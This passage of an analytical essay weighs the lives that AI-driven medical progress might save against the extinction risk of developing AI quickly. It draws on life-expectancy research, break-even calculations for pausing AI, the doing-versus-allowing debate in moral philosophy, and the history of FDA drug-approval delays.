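A forum post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and might push forecasts upwards. That matters less now, because AI has already passed the slow scenario in programming and mathematics. The post also questioned the institute's presentation of 23% as the chance of rapid progress. The institute had asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average expert said 23%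 would choose the rapid one. The institute corrected its report. Because the 23% is a predicted vote share rather than a probability, it can't be used to combine the slow and rapid forecasts into one overall estimate.

### A century of progress in ten years

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects much larger gains. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years of its arrival. He imagines an AI that does nearly everything biologists do, including choosing experiments and directing the people or robots that run them. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei expects treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers.

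Amodei argues that research is slow because cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and good data are scarce. More intelligence does little about these limits at first, though it may make it possible to get around them later. But he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.

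Amodei believes AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. And most don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments must wait for the results of others.

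Amodei also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. He expects a drug that works very well to take about a year from start to finish, compared with about three years for rentosertib's phase 3 trial alone. He says he didn't use a rigorous method to make his list of likely advances, and that it will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

The essay also suggests that lifespans could double. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so Amodei considers another doubling, to 150, "on trend" (quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*). At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, he said that if a doubling would otherwise take 100 years, AI might achieve it in five to ten, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. The argument's weak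 point is its assumption that ordinary medicine would double lifespans in a century.

### Why life expectancy is rising more slowly

Much of the twentieth-century rise in life expectancy came from preventing child deaths, and rich countries now have few left to prevent. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. Among people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive year of birth. At that pace, people born there in 1980 would live to 100 on average. But under all six forecasting methods, the gain slows to between 0.22 and 0.29 years for those born from 1939 to 2000, and no group born by 2000 reaches an average of 100.

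In Switzerland, falling death rates before age five explain more than half of the slowdown. Those deaths have already happened or been avoided, so better medicine for old age can't change that part of the result. Even if future death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, Swiss life expectancy would rise by only 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 for people born from 1900 to 1938. Andrade and colleagues also tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. Some were too pessimistic, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown.

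S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher, argues that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing. He says an old person who survives one disease soon gets another. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes his team's study of ten long-lived or wealthy populations from 1990 to 2019. Gains in life expectancy slowed in all of them except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, which has the longest-lived population, the team expects only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

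Regional data suggest that the slowdown is partly avoidable. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of Western Europe in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. The average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from about 100 days in the 1990s to 55 just before the pandemic for men, and from 72 days to 35 for women. But in the regions with the highest life expectancy, the gain stayed at roughly two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. Much of the slowdown elsewhere was linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, far below any plausible limit on human lifespan.

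These figures allow a rough test of Amodei's doubling. A century of progress at the pace of the leading regions would add 12 to 21 years to life expectancy. It would add 25 years at the pace of the record for women's life expectancy, which rose by three months a year over 160 years. These gains would bring American life expectancy to between 91 and 104, a range that includes the panel's 95. Even if AI compressed a century of ordinary progress into ten years, that alone would leave life expectancy far below 150. Reaching 150 would require medicine to slow ageing itself, which it has never done in people.

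### Whether medicine could slow ageing

In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the biologist William Mair argues that past trends can't settle whether life expectancy can rise much further. He agrees with Olshansky that medicine did not slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, but says no health programme in that period was trying to. Olshansky's team says the limits it found could be passed.

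The best evidence that ageing can be slowed comes from animals. Worms, flies and mice live longer and get age-related diseases later if researchers feed them 20% to 30% fewer calories. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. The effects in mammals have been smaller. Coey (2026) reports that the drug rapamycin has given the strongest results in a large American programme of mouse experiments, extending life by about 10%. In people, a 10% increase would be about eight years.

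Stopping ageing completely would extend life far more. An American aged 70 can expect to live another 15 years, but Coey estimates that they could expect about 50 more if their risk of dying stayed at its present level. At least one mammal, the naked mole-rat, comes close to this, with little or no rise in mortality as it ages, but nobody knows how to give people the same biology.

de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argues that a modest first success could lead to much larger ones. A treatment that added 20 years would keep people alive long enough to benefit from the next, and they might never run out of time if treatments kept improving fast enough. This could make a small initial gain very valuable, but only if the later treatments arrive, and nobody has yet achieved the first.

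Random DNA changes that build up in cells may also set a limit on lifespan that ordinary anti-ageing treatments can't remove. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, modelled people who age only because of these mutations. In their model, people who did not age at all would have a median lifespan of 1,759 years. The mutations reduce it to between 146 and 194 years, mainly because the brain and heart rarely replace their cells. The liver, which does replace its cells, could last for thousands of years.

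If this model is right, medicine could roughly double lifespans, as Jones and Amodei imagine, but Bostrom's 1,400 years would also require a way to repair or replace cells in the brain and heart. In Bostrom's undiscounted calculation, the cutoff is 97% for a 33-year-old who would otherwise die at 73 and instead gains 1,400 years. If that person lives only to 170, the cutoff falls to 71%. With a 3% discount rate, the shorter lifespan makes almost no difference to the cutoff.

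### How the forecasts compare with the models

The table converts each change in life expectancy into a constant mortality rate, as Jones's model does. Bostrom's figures are for remaining years of life.

| Comparison | Life expectancy | Yearly mortality | Fall in mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, slow to rapid progress, 2100 | 85 → 95 | 1.18% → 1.05% | 11% |
| Panel, today to rapid progress, 2100 | 79 → 95 | 1.27% → 1.05% | 17% |
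| Amodei | 75 → 150 | 1.33% → 0.67% | 50% |
| Jones | 100 → 200 | 1% → 0.5% | 50% |
| Bostrom | 40 → 1,400 | 2.5% → 0.07% | 97% |

The panel's ten extra years of life expectancy would still be a huge medical achievement, since they would require cutting the death rate at every age by more than half. In the models, though, they correspond to a fall in the death rate of only about a tenth. For a fall of that size, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 9.7% with growth of 10%. With the panel's median growth of 5%, the cutoff is 8.2%, or 4.8% if the medical gain takes 60 years to arrive.

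The wait is likely to be long, because the panel's life-expectancy forecast is for 2100, when someone who is now 40 would be 114. The forecast is for period life expectancy, which applies one year's death rates to a whole life, so babies born in 2100 would live longer than 95 years on average if medicine kept improving during their lives.

A median forecast can also leave out a small chance of a very large gain. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of cutting mortality by a tenth and a 10% chance of cutting it by nine-tenths. The median gain is still a tenth, but with growth of 10% and an immediate medical gain, the cutoff rises from 9.7% to 16%. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of a cure for ageing could therefore share the panel's median forecast and still accept a much larger risk. Surveys measure such small chances badly. The forum post cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the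 median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events.

### Slow progress and a policy of slowing down

The ten-year difference between the scenarios is not an estimate of the effect of a deliberate slowdown. AI might advance slowly because the technology proves difficult, which would hold back medical AI as well. But a government that restricted only the most dangerous systems could leave medical research unrestricted or spend more on it.

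The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's median date for general AI is 2050. Experts who imagined slow progress before 2030 may therefore still have expected very capable AI for much of the century. If so, the ten years measure the benefit of getting advanced AI sooner, which would be smaller than the benefit of having it at all.

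The panel also expects faster progress to bring more danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If such a catastrophe killed only slightly more than a tenth of people, the difference would raise the average person's risk of death by a little under one percentage point. If it killed everyone, the increase would be eight points. Under Jones's formula, that is about the largest increase the panel's median gains would justify if the medicine arrived at once, and more than they would justify if it took 60 years.

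## How many deaths a delay would cost

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, more people would die if it were delayed, regardless of who is to blame. In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant estimated that a ten-year pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the people now alive. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, estimates nearly a billion deaths from a ten-year delay.

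The figure of 680 million is 68 million deaths a year multiplied by ten years. The yearly number is rising because the world's population is growing and ageing. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2025) gives UN figures of 63 million deaths in 2025 and 123 million in 2100, and the debate participant expected about 74 million in 2035. To reach Barnett's total, almost 100 million people would have to die each year, which is well above anything likely in the next decade.

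### A better count

To get 680 million, one has to assume that AI would prevent every death in the world from the day it arrived. Even Bostrom's hopes for superintelligence don't go that far. If everyone had the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, roughly 6 million people would still die each year. A more realistic count multiplies three numbers:

deaths from a year's delay = deaths in a year × share that AI-enabled medicine could prevent × share of those it reaches

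The first share should include only deaths that ordinary medicine would not have prevented anyway. The table starts from 68 million deaths a year.

| What AI-enabled medicine does | Share preventable | Share reached | Deaths from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents every death | 100% | 100% | 68 million |
| Stops ageing for everyone | 91% | 100% | 62 million |
| Halves mortality for half of those at risk | 50% | 50% | 17 million |
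| Cuts mortality by a tenth for everyone | 10% | 100% | 6.8 million |
| Cuts mortality by a tenth for half of those at risk | 10% | 50% | 3.4 million |

The expert panel's median forecasts imply a gain close to that in the fourth row. Saving 6.8 million lives a year would be an enormous achievement, but it is a tenth of the number used in the online debate.

The share a treatment reaches means the share of deaths, which can differ from the share of people. According to *All countries*, from the French demographic institute INED, Europe and Northern America have 14% of the world's population but 19% of its deaths, because their people are older. A treatment that reached only those regions would therefore prevent more deaths than their share of the population suggests.

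### Why a year's delay moves every later gain back a year

New medicine would also take time to reach people. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, argues that even if AI could invent drugs instantly, approval would take at least seven years. If sufficiently capable AI arrived in 2030, he would expect it to significantly affect the drugs people take starting in the early 2040s. One might conclude that a one-year delay would cause very few deaths, since AI would save hardly anyone in its first year.

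A one-year delay would lose a full year of AI's eventual benefit, even if that benefit builds up gradually. Suppose AI prevents 1 million deaths in its first year, 2 million in its second, and so on up to 10 million in its tenth year and every year after that. If it arrives a year late, it prevents none in what would have been the first year, 1 million in the second, and 9 million in the tenth. A million more people die in each of those ten years, and from the eleventh year there is no difference. The total is 10 million deaths, the number AI would prevent in one year at its full benefit. A slower build-up would spread the same loss over more years.

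The build-up changes who would die because of a delay. A person who is 85 when AI arrives would probably die before the new drugs were ready, with or without the delay. The extra deaths would instead be among people who are old or ill when the treatments appear, and there will be more of them each year as the population ages.

The world could recover some of the lost time if it used the delay to expand trial networks, factories and clinics, so that treatments spread faster once they existed. A slowdown would also set medicine back less than a complete stop of the same length. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, in which companies would keep moving towards superintelligence, but slowly and safely. Five years of such a slowdown might set medicine back by only two or three years.

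### How much risk a year must remove

Suppose a year's delay lowers the chance of human extinction by Δ. With N people alive, it saves Δ × N lives on average. If it also costs D lives through later medicine, it saves more lives than it costs when

Δ > D / N

With 68 million deaths and INED's world population of 8.3 billion, D/N is 0.82%. If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay is expected to save more lives than it loses when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.2%. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold is about 0.08 points. These are simple calculations from population figures, not published estimates, and they exclude people not yet born.

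Assumptions about how many deaths AI would prevent can reverse the conclusion of the online debate. The participant who arrived at 680 million deaths assumed that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of extinction. Removing that one percentage point of risk would save 83 million lives on average, far fewer than the 680 million lost to the delay. But if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would lead to 68 million deaths, and the pause would save more lives than that. The two sides could therefore agree about the risk of extinction and still disagree about the pause if they expected AI to prevent different numbers of deaths.

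Bostrom's timing models make waiting harder to justify because they assume a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. At that rate, more than 200 million people would die each year, about three times the real number, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than his models imply.

If later years are not discounted, his formula favours waiting as long as

fall in risk over the next year > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

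P is the risk of launching now, and m₀ and m₁ are the mortality rates before and after a successful launch. The formula includes (1 − P) because people who die while waiting miss a long life only if the launch would have succeeded. The m₁ term accounts for the extra year that everyone else lives during the delay. At a 20% risk, the risk must fall by 1.9 percentage points a year to justify waiting if we use Bostrom's mortality rate, but by only 0.5 points if we use the real rate of 0.77%.

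That greatly changes the best launch date. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's death rate is the eight months described earlier. Under real death rates, which would rise to about 0.9% over a decade as people now alive grow older, the best wait is about ten years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 7%. Bostrom's preference for short delays therefore depends a good deal on an assumption he made for simplicity.

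Delay would also postpone the much greater prosperity that Barnett expects from AI, which is a loss to anyone who discounts the future. At a 3% discount rate and a 10% risk, Bostrom's method with real death rates implies that the risk must fall by 0.3 percentage points a year to justify waiting if AI leaves the quality of life unchanged, but by 1.9 points if AI doubles it.

### Counting years instead of lives

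As in the earlier comparison of ordinary deaths with extinction, counting years instead of lives makes a difference, because many of the people whom medicine saves will be old. IPS News puts life expectancy at age 65 at 18 years worldwide. According to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024), the UN expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at age 80 or above, compared with 17% in 1995. If the people whom AI saves gain ten years each on average, and extinction would cost everyone 40, the break-even falls to a quarter of its previous value:

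0.82 × 10/40 = 0.2 percentage points

Extinction would also cost everyone the ten years that medicine would have added, which brings the figure down a little further, to 0.16.

This adjustment disappears if AI stops ageing. An 80-year-old saved by AI could then expect to live as many more years as anyone else, perhaps 1,400, and extinction would take that many years from everyone. The break-even goes back up to about 0.8 points. Someone who expects modest medical progress should therefore be much more willing to accept a delay than someone who expects a cure for ageing, because AI would save fewer people and each of them would gain less.

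The next table gives the share of the existing risk that a year's delay would have to remove.

| Risk of extinction without delay | AI prevents every death, counted in lives | AI prevents every death, those saved gain 10 years | AI prevents a tenth of deaths, counted in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41% | 10% | 4% |
| 4% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

For someone who puts the risk from AI at 25%, even slow progress in safety would justify waiting. For someone who puts it at 2% and expects AI to end disease, a year's delay would be justified only if that year of safety work removed almost half of the risk.

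### What a pause might achieve

Nobody has measured how much risk a pause would remove, so the published figures are personal judgments. In another online exchange, one participant thought a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could easily halve the risk, because it would greatly increase the amount of safety work. A sceptic doubted that even a long delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount.

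If every death during the delay is counted, a five-year pause must lower the risk by 4.1 percentage points to be justified, so halving the risk is enough only if it starts above 8.2%. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, halving any risk above 0.8% is enough. On the sceptic's view, a pause isn't justified in either case, unless "tiny" means about a tenth of a percentage point a year and AI's medical benefits are modest.

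They also disagreed about values. The first participant would accept a year's delay to reduce existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, allowing for the chance that war or a pandemic during the delay would leave AI in worse hands. If the deaths during the delay were the only harm, the participant would accept it for 0.002 points. The sceptic thought the common-sense figure was closer to one point, since societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. The first participant replied that people care much more about the deaths of children and young adults than about deaths in old age. A third participant thought no government would knowingly accept even a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner. None of them cited a survey.

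Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at up to 75% with almost no effort. The gap is 68 points, or nearly seven for each year. But the ten-year plan also involves far more money and cooperation, so time can't account for the whole gap, and a takeover might not kill everyone. If one takeover in four did, which is a guess from another online discussion, the gap in extinction risk would be 17 points, or 1.7 for each year. That is still twice the highest break-even in lives. If time accounted for less than half of the gap, a delay would cost more lives than it saved, at least if AI would prevent every death.

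An average per year can also mislead, because the first months of a pause may be far more useful than the last, especially once researchers have a finished system to study. Bostrom adds that pausing too early might achieve little and make people less willing to pause again.

A badly designed pause could increase the risk. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret or military projects, or to less cooperative countries. Better chips and algorithms could also accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended. If a temporary pause became permanent, the world would lose the medical advances entirely instead of getting them a year or two late.

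Repeated gambles are a problem here too, since a society that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. One participant in the online discussions replied that the choice need not recur, because once AI had cured ageing, taking further risks would prevent few deaths. That answer works for a single launch, but not if each new generation of AI brings both a new danger and a further medical gain.

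People who would die during a delay might be able to have their brains preserved for later revival. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends this, claiming it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. If later technology could revive those people, a delay would cause fewer permanent deaths. But nobody has revived a preserved human brain, and hardly any of the people who die each year have arranged to preserve theirs, so brain preservation currently does little to reduce the count.

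### The weight of future generations

Longtermists, who think that effects on the distant future matter most, reject the whole comparison because it leaves out almost everyone who might ever live. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and could support 10²³ people if each star supported 10 billion. Each second of delay in settling those stars would then mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

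Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than advancing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a minute fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One percentage point of a future lasting a billion years is 10 million years, so by his reasoning, removing one point of existential risk is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion, and the deaths of 68 million people would barely change that threshold.

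In the same essay, Bostrom reaches a less definite conclusion for people who take a person-affecting view. On that view, extinction would deprive each living person of about 40 years of life, a disaster he places in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. If some people now alive might survive to enjoy a very long future, they have reason to want both safety and speed. Bostrom takes up the problem of balancing the two in his 2026 paper.

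Counting far fewer than 10²³ future people is enough to change the break-even. At the present rate of 132 million births a year, about 13 billion people will be born in the next century. Counting their lives as well as those of people now alive lowers the first break-even figure from 0.82 points to 0.3. Someone who cares about the next few generations but ignores everything later could therefore accept a delay that they would reject if they counted only people now alive.

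### Barnett's answer

Barnett replies that Bostrom's 2003 argument fits an asteroid better than it fits AI. A large enough asteroid would leave a lifeless planet, but an AI that killed everyone would presumably survive, build its own civilisation and perhaps settle the stars. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, terrible for eight billion people but not the loss of the entire future. If so, the comparison is again between the people AI might kill and the people it might save. He argues that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to save those lives.

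Barnett would accept a year's delay to remove ten percentage points of extinction risk, but not a decade's delay to remove one point. The first delay removes about twelve times the break-even amount of 0.82 points a year. The second removes 0.1 points a year, so it is a bad trade only if AI would prevent more than about 12% of deaths, or about half of all deaths if the people saved gained ten years each. His second judgment therefore depends on AI making medicine very successful, and on setting aside the distant future.

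Several readers challenged the idea of replacement. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI could maintain itself. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too. Denkenberger argued that a future run by AI would almost certainly not be exactly as good as one run by people, and that even a slight difference would add up to an enormous one over 10²³ lives.

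Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone one, so humans would keep control for a period that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replied that even if humanity had a 99% chance of losing control eventually, the remaining 1% would still involve astronomical stakes. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show which future would be better. That depends on whether the AI's civilisation would contain less of value than a human one, which it might if the AI had no conscious experience or cared about nothing worthwhile. Barnett thinks sophisticated AI could be conscious, but nobody can yet settle whether it could.

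Barnett also argues that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, when experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty or thirty. He says people would not accept a devastating war now just because someone had calculated that it would bring benefits in a billion years. Guthmann replies that Barnett can't claim ignorance about the harms while taking the benefits for granted, since the medical gains are also decades away and uncertain. Extinction's main long-term effect on humanity is also easy to predict, unlike the long-term effects of most policies.

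Finally, Barnett thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and he expects the same of AI. That is a good reason to doubt the value of a pause spent only on theory. But this method works only if people survive a failure and can learn from it, so it gives no protection against a first failure that kills everyone. A reader called titotal added that if people learn by living with a technology, they will find it harder to adapt when it changes very quickly, which is a reason to slow AI down without stopping it.

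## Whether those who slow AI are responsible for the deaths

Delaying AI could lead to millions of deaths without making anyone a killer. The best-known argument that it would make people killers is in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He thinks AI could fix scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that AI could have prevented if it had existed "a form of murder".

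This accusation combines three claims: that the deaths are a real loss, that slowing AI causes them, and that causing them in this way is as bad as killing. A smaller example helps to separate them. A company has made a cure for a fatal disease and is about to send it to a patient. An official stops the delivery, and the patient dies.

Her death is clearly a harm, and it would be just as bad for her if a landslide had blocked the road. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI should therefore count deaths like hers, whoever is to blame for them.

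### Whether the official causes the death

On a simple view of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The official causes the patient's death in this sense, but causation of this kind is easy to establish and proves little about blame. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out, someone who forgets to water a plant also causes its death in this sense. So a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure causes the deaths of the patients it would have saved.

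Even causation is harder to show with AI than in the case of the patient, whose cure already exists and is on its way to her. A law that slows AI causes a particular death only if AI would have led to a treatment that reached that person in time. It also matters whether the law slows AI in science and medicine, and Fortune (2023), in an early reply to Andreessen, asked whether anyone seriously wanted that.

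A delay could have real victims even if nobody could ever name them. If an official destroyed 1,000 doses of a drug that saves one patient in ten, about 100 people would die, though no one could say which.

### Killing, letting die and preventing a rescue

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels argued that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and does nothing. Most people struggle to see a moral difference between the two men. If killing and letting die are always morally equivalent, it does not matter whether the official killed people or let them die, and Andreessen's comparison with murder looks stronger.

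The same reasoning would condemn many other people. Millions of children die of malnutrition, dehydration and measles, and an investor who could have paid for vaccines but bought shares in a software company would be as guilty as a regulator who slowed AI. Few people believe that, and Rachels's example does not require them to. The philosopher Shelly Kagan points out that the difference between killing and letting die can matter in some cases even if it does not matter in the pair Rachels compares.

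Warren Quinn's view is closer to what most people think. He holds that people's right not to be harmed is stronger than their right to be helped, so killing needs a stronger justification than letting die. He adds that an unjustified failure to help can still be as bad as an unjustified killing.

The official does not clearly kill people or merely let them die, because he acts but the disease causes the deaths. Philosophers compare such cases to removing a safety net. If someone jumps from a burning building and an enemy removes the firefighters' net, the enemy seems to have killed the jumper. But a man who phones his accountant to cancel a donation that would have saved people in a poor village seems only to let them die.

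Quinn counts every removal of protection as doing harm, while Samuel Rickless counts nearly every one as allowing it. Jeff McMahan thinks it depends on who provided the protection. In his view, people who withdraw their own help before it takes effect, or while it still needs their effort, merely let the victim die, but people who take away someone else's help do harm. Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as a separate category, and considers it worse than letting die if the means of rescue belong to someone else. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place such acts between killing and letting die. On all of these views except Rickless's, the official has done something worse than standing by, because the cure was not his.

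Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, imagines a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. A parked car will stop the boulder, but Bob has been bitten by a snake and will die unless he drives the car to hospital. Woollard thinks Bob may take the car if he owns it, even though Victor will die, but not if Victor owns it.

An official who seized a cure the patient had already bought would be like Bob taking Victor's car. An AI company that pauses its own research is like Bob driving off in his own car. A government that orders the company to pause is in between, because the research belongs to neither the government nor the patients.

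The reason for acting also affects how people describe such cases. In surveys that Woollard discusses, people disagreed about whether someone who removes a rock from the path of a runaway cart harms the person it then hits. They were more likely to say she did if she knew the victim would be badly hurt and she could easily have left the rock alone. Similarly, a government that slowed AI for a trivial reason, knowing that people would die as a result, would look much more like a killer than one that was trying to prevent a disaster.

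### A cure that nobody has discovered

Barnett, who wants faster AI largely for the sake of people alive today, said in a forum exchange in 2026 that if he had cancer and someone stopped scientists from developing a cure in time, that person would have harmed him, even if they described the loss as a forgone benefit. Someone replied that this holds only if developing the cure does not seriously endanger other people, which is the main point in dispute about AI. Barnett agreed that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

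Another critic argued that people have no claim to undiscovered technology. Cancer patients can sue a factory whose pollution made them ill, but not a scientist for retiring too early or an agency for refusing a research grant. Barnett answered that a government that bans AI research uses force, like someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head.

The critic did not think that responsibility for the deaths depended on the use of force. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without using force. Someone who forces a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist, but not the people whom the scientist's later discoveries might have saved.

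Barnett replied that it makes no difference whether anyone can sue, because the question is whether the death is a harm that people should try to prevent. The critic then accepted that the patient suffers a harm, but blamed the disease for it. People demand a stronger justification for harming others than for failing to help them, so the critic thought it unfair to call regulation harmful and preferred to say it has a cost in lives.

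"Cost" is the more accurate word, but the critic is wrong to put all the blame on the disease. Blaming the disease wouldn't excuse the official, or a government that banned cancer research out of spite. The accusation is weaker for AI because a patient has less of a claim to a discovery that nobody has made than to a medicine already on its way. On Hanser's account, an act prevents a rescue only if the rescue was in prospect. The patient's claim grows stronger as a cure gets closer, so withholding a finished drug designed by AI would be much harder to defend than slowing research that might lead to one.

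### Deaths that nobody intends

Murder usually means killing on purpose. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. Many people accept, for instance, that a pilot may bomb a military target knowing that some civilians nearby will die, but may not bomb civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender.

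Suppose the official closes the factory making the cure because it might explode and kill the people living nearby. He knows the patient will die, but her death does nothing to protect the neighbours, and he would be delighted if she recovered. People who want to slow AI for safety are in the same position. They foresee deaths but do not intend them, so "murder" is the wrong word.

Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and say that she intended only to relieve the pain. The good must be large enough to justify the harm, and the person must look for less harmful ways to achieve the good. Michael Walzer adds that people who cause such harm should accept some extra risk or loss to reduce it.

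The official should therefore confirm that the danger is real, get the factory repaired quickly and look for somewhere else to make the cure. A government that slowed AI would likewise have to keep the restrictions no broader or longer than safety required, and could pay for faster clinical trials in the meantime. The same test applies to AI companies, which don't intend to cause human extinction but still have to show that the benefits justify the risk and that no safer route would provide the same benefits.

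### Deaths from slow drug approval

Governments face a similar choice when they decide how much testing a new drug needs. Since 1962, American law has required companies to prove to the FDA that a new drug is effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the effectiveness requirement had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16, and that it cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. His result influenced American policy for decades, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021).

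Peltzman measured the loss in money, whereas Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, tried to count lives. From death rates and discussions with medical experts, Gieringer estimated that new drugs between 1950 and 1977 had prevented 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 Americans, or roughly 19 to 38 for each decade's new drugs. In a population of about 200 million, introducing a decade's new drugs a year late would mean 37,000 to 76,000 lives lost. FDA approval took 8 to 19 months on average at the time, which implied a loss of 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade.

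Gieringer's clearest case is timolol, a heart drug. In November 1981 the FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a trial suggested that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer estimates that 4,000 to 5,800 people died because of that delay. If the delay is counted from 1974, when there was already some evidence for drugs of this type, the estimate rises to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. But a related drug was already on sale, and doctors could legally have prescribed it for the same purpose, so the FDA was not solely responsible.

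These early estimates may be too high. The number of new drugs began to fall some months before the 1962 law took effect, and it also fell in other countries. Gieringer acknowledges that earlier approval does not always save lives earlier, since drugs for high blood pressure were not widely used until a public campaign more than a decade after the first approvals.

Caution also prevented a disaster, because the FDA had not yet approved thalidomide when doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide and might have harmed 10,000 to 19,000 more in the United States if the FDA had approved it. Gieringer thinks the country was largely lucky, because most later animal experiments did not reveal the danger.

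A later reform provides better evidence. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that earlier access to drugs was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The estimates of years gained are converted from economic gains rather than counted from patients, but even the lowest exceeds the highest estimate of years lost.

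The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the best figure for pancreatic cancer is 27.9%, but that even 2.5% is too lax for less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer. The FDA already has some flexibility. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, seriously ill people who have run out of other treatments can try drugs that newly diagnosed patients might consider too risky.

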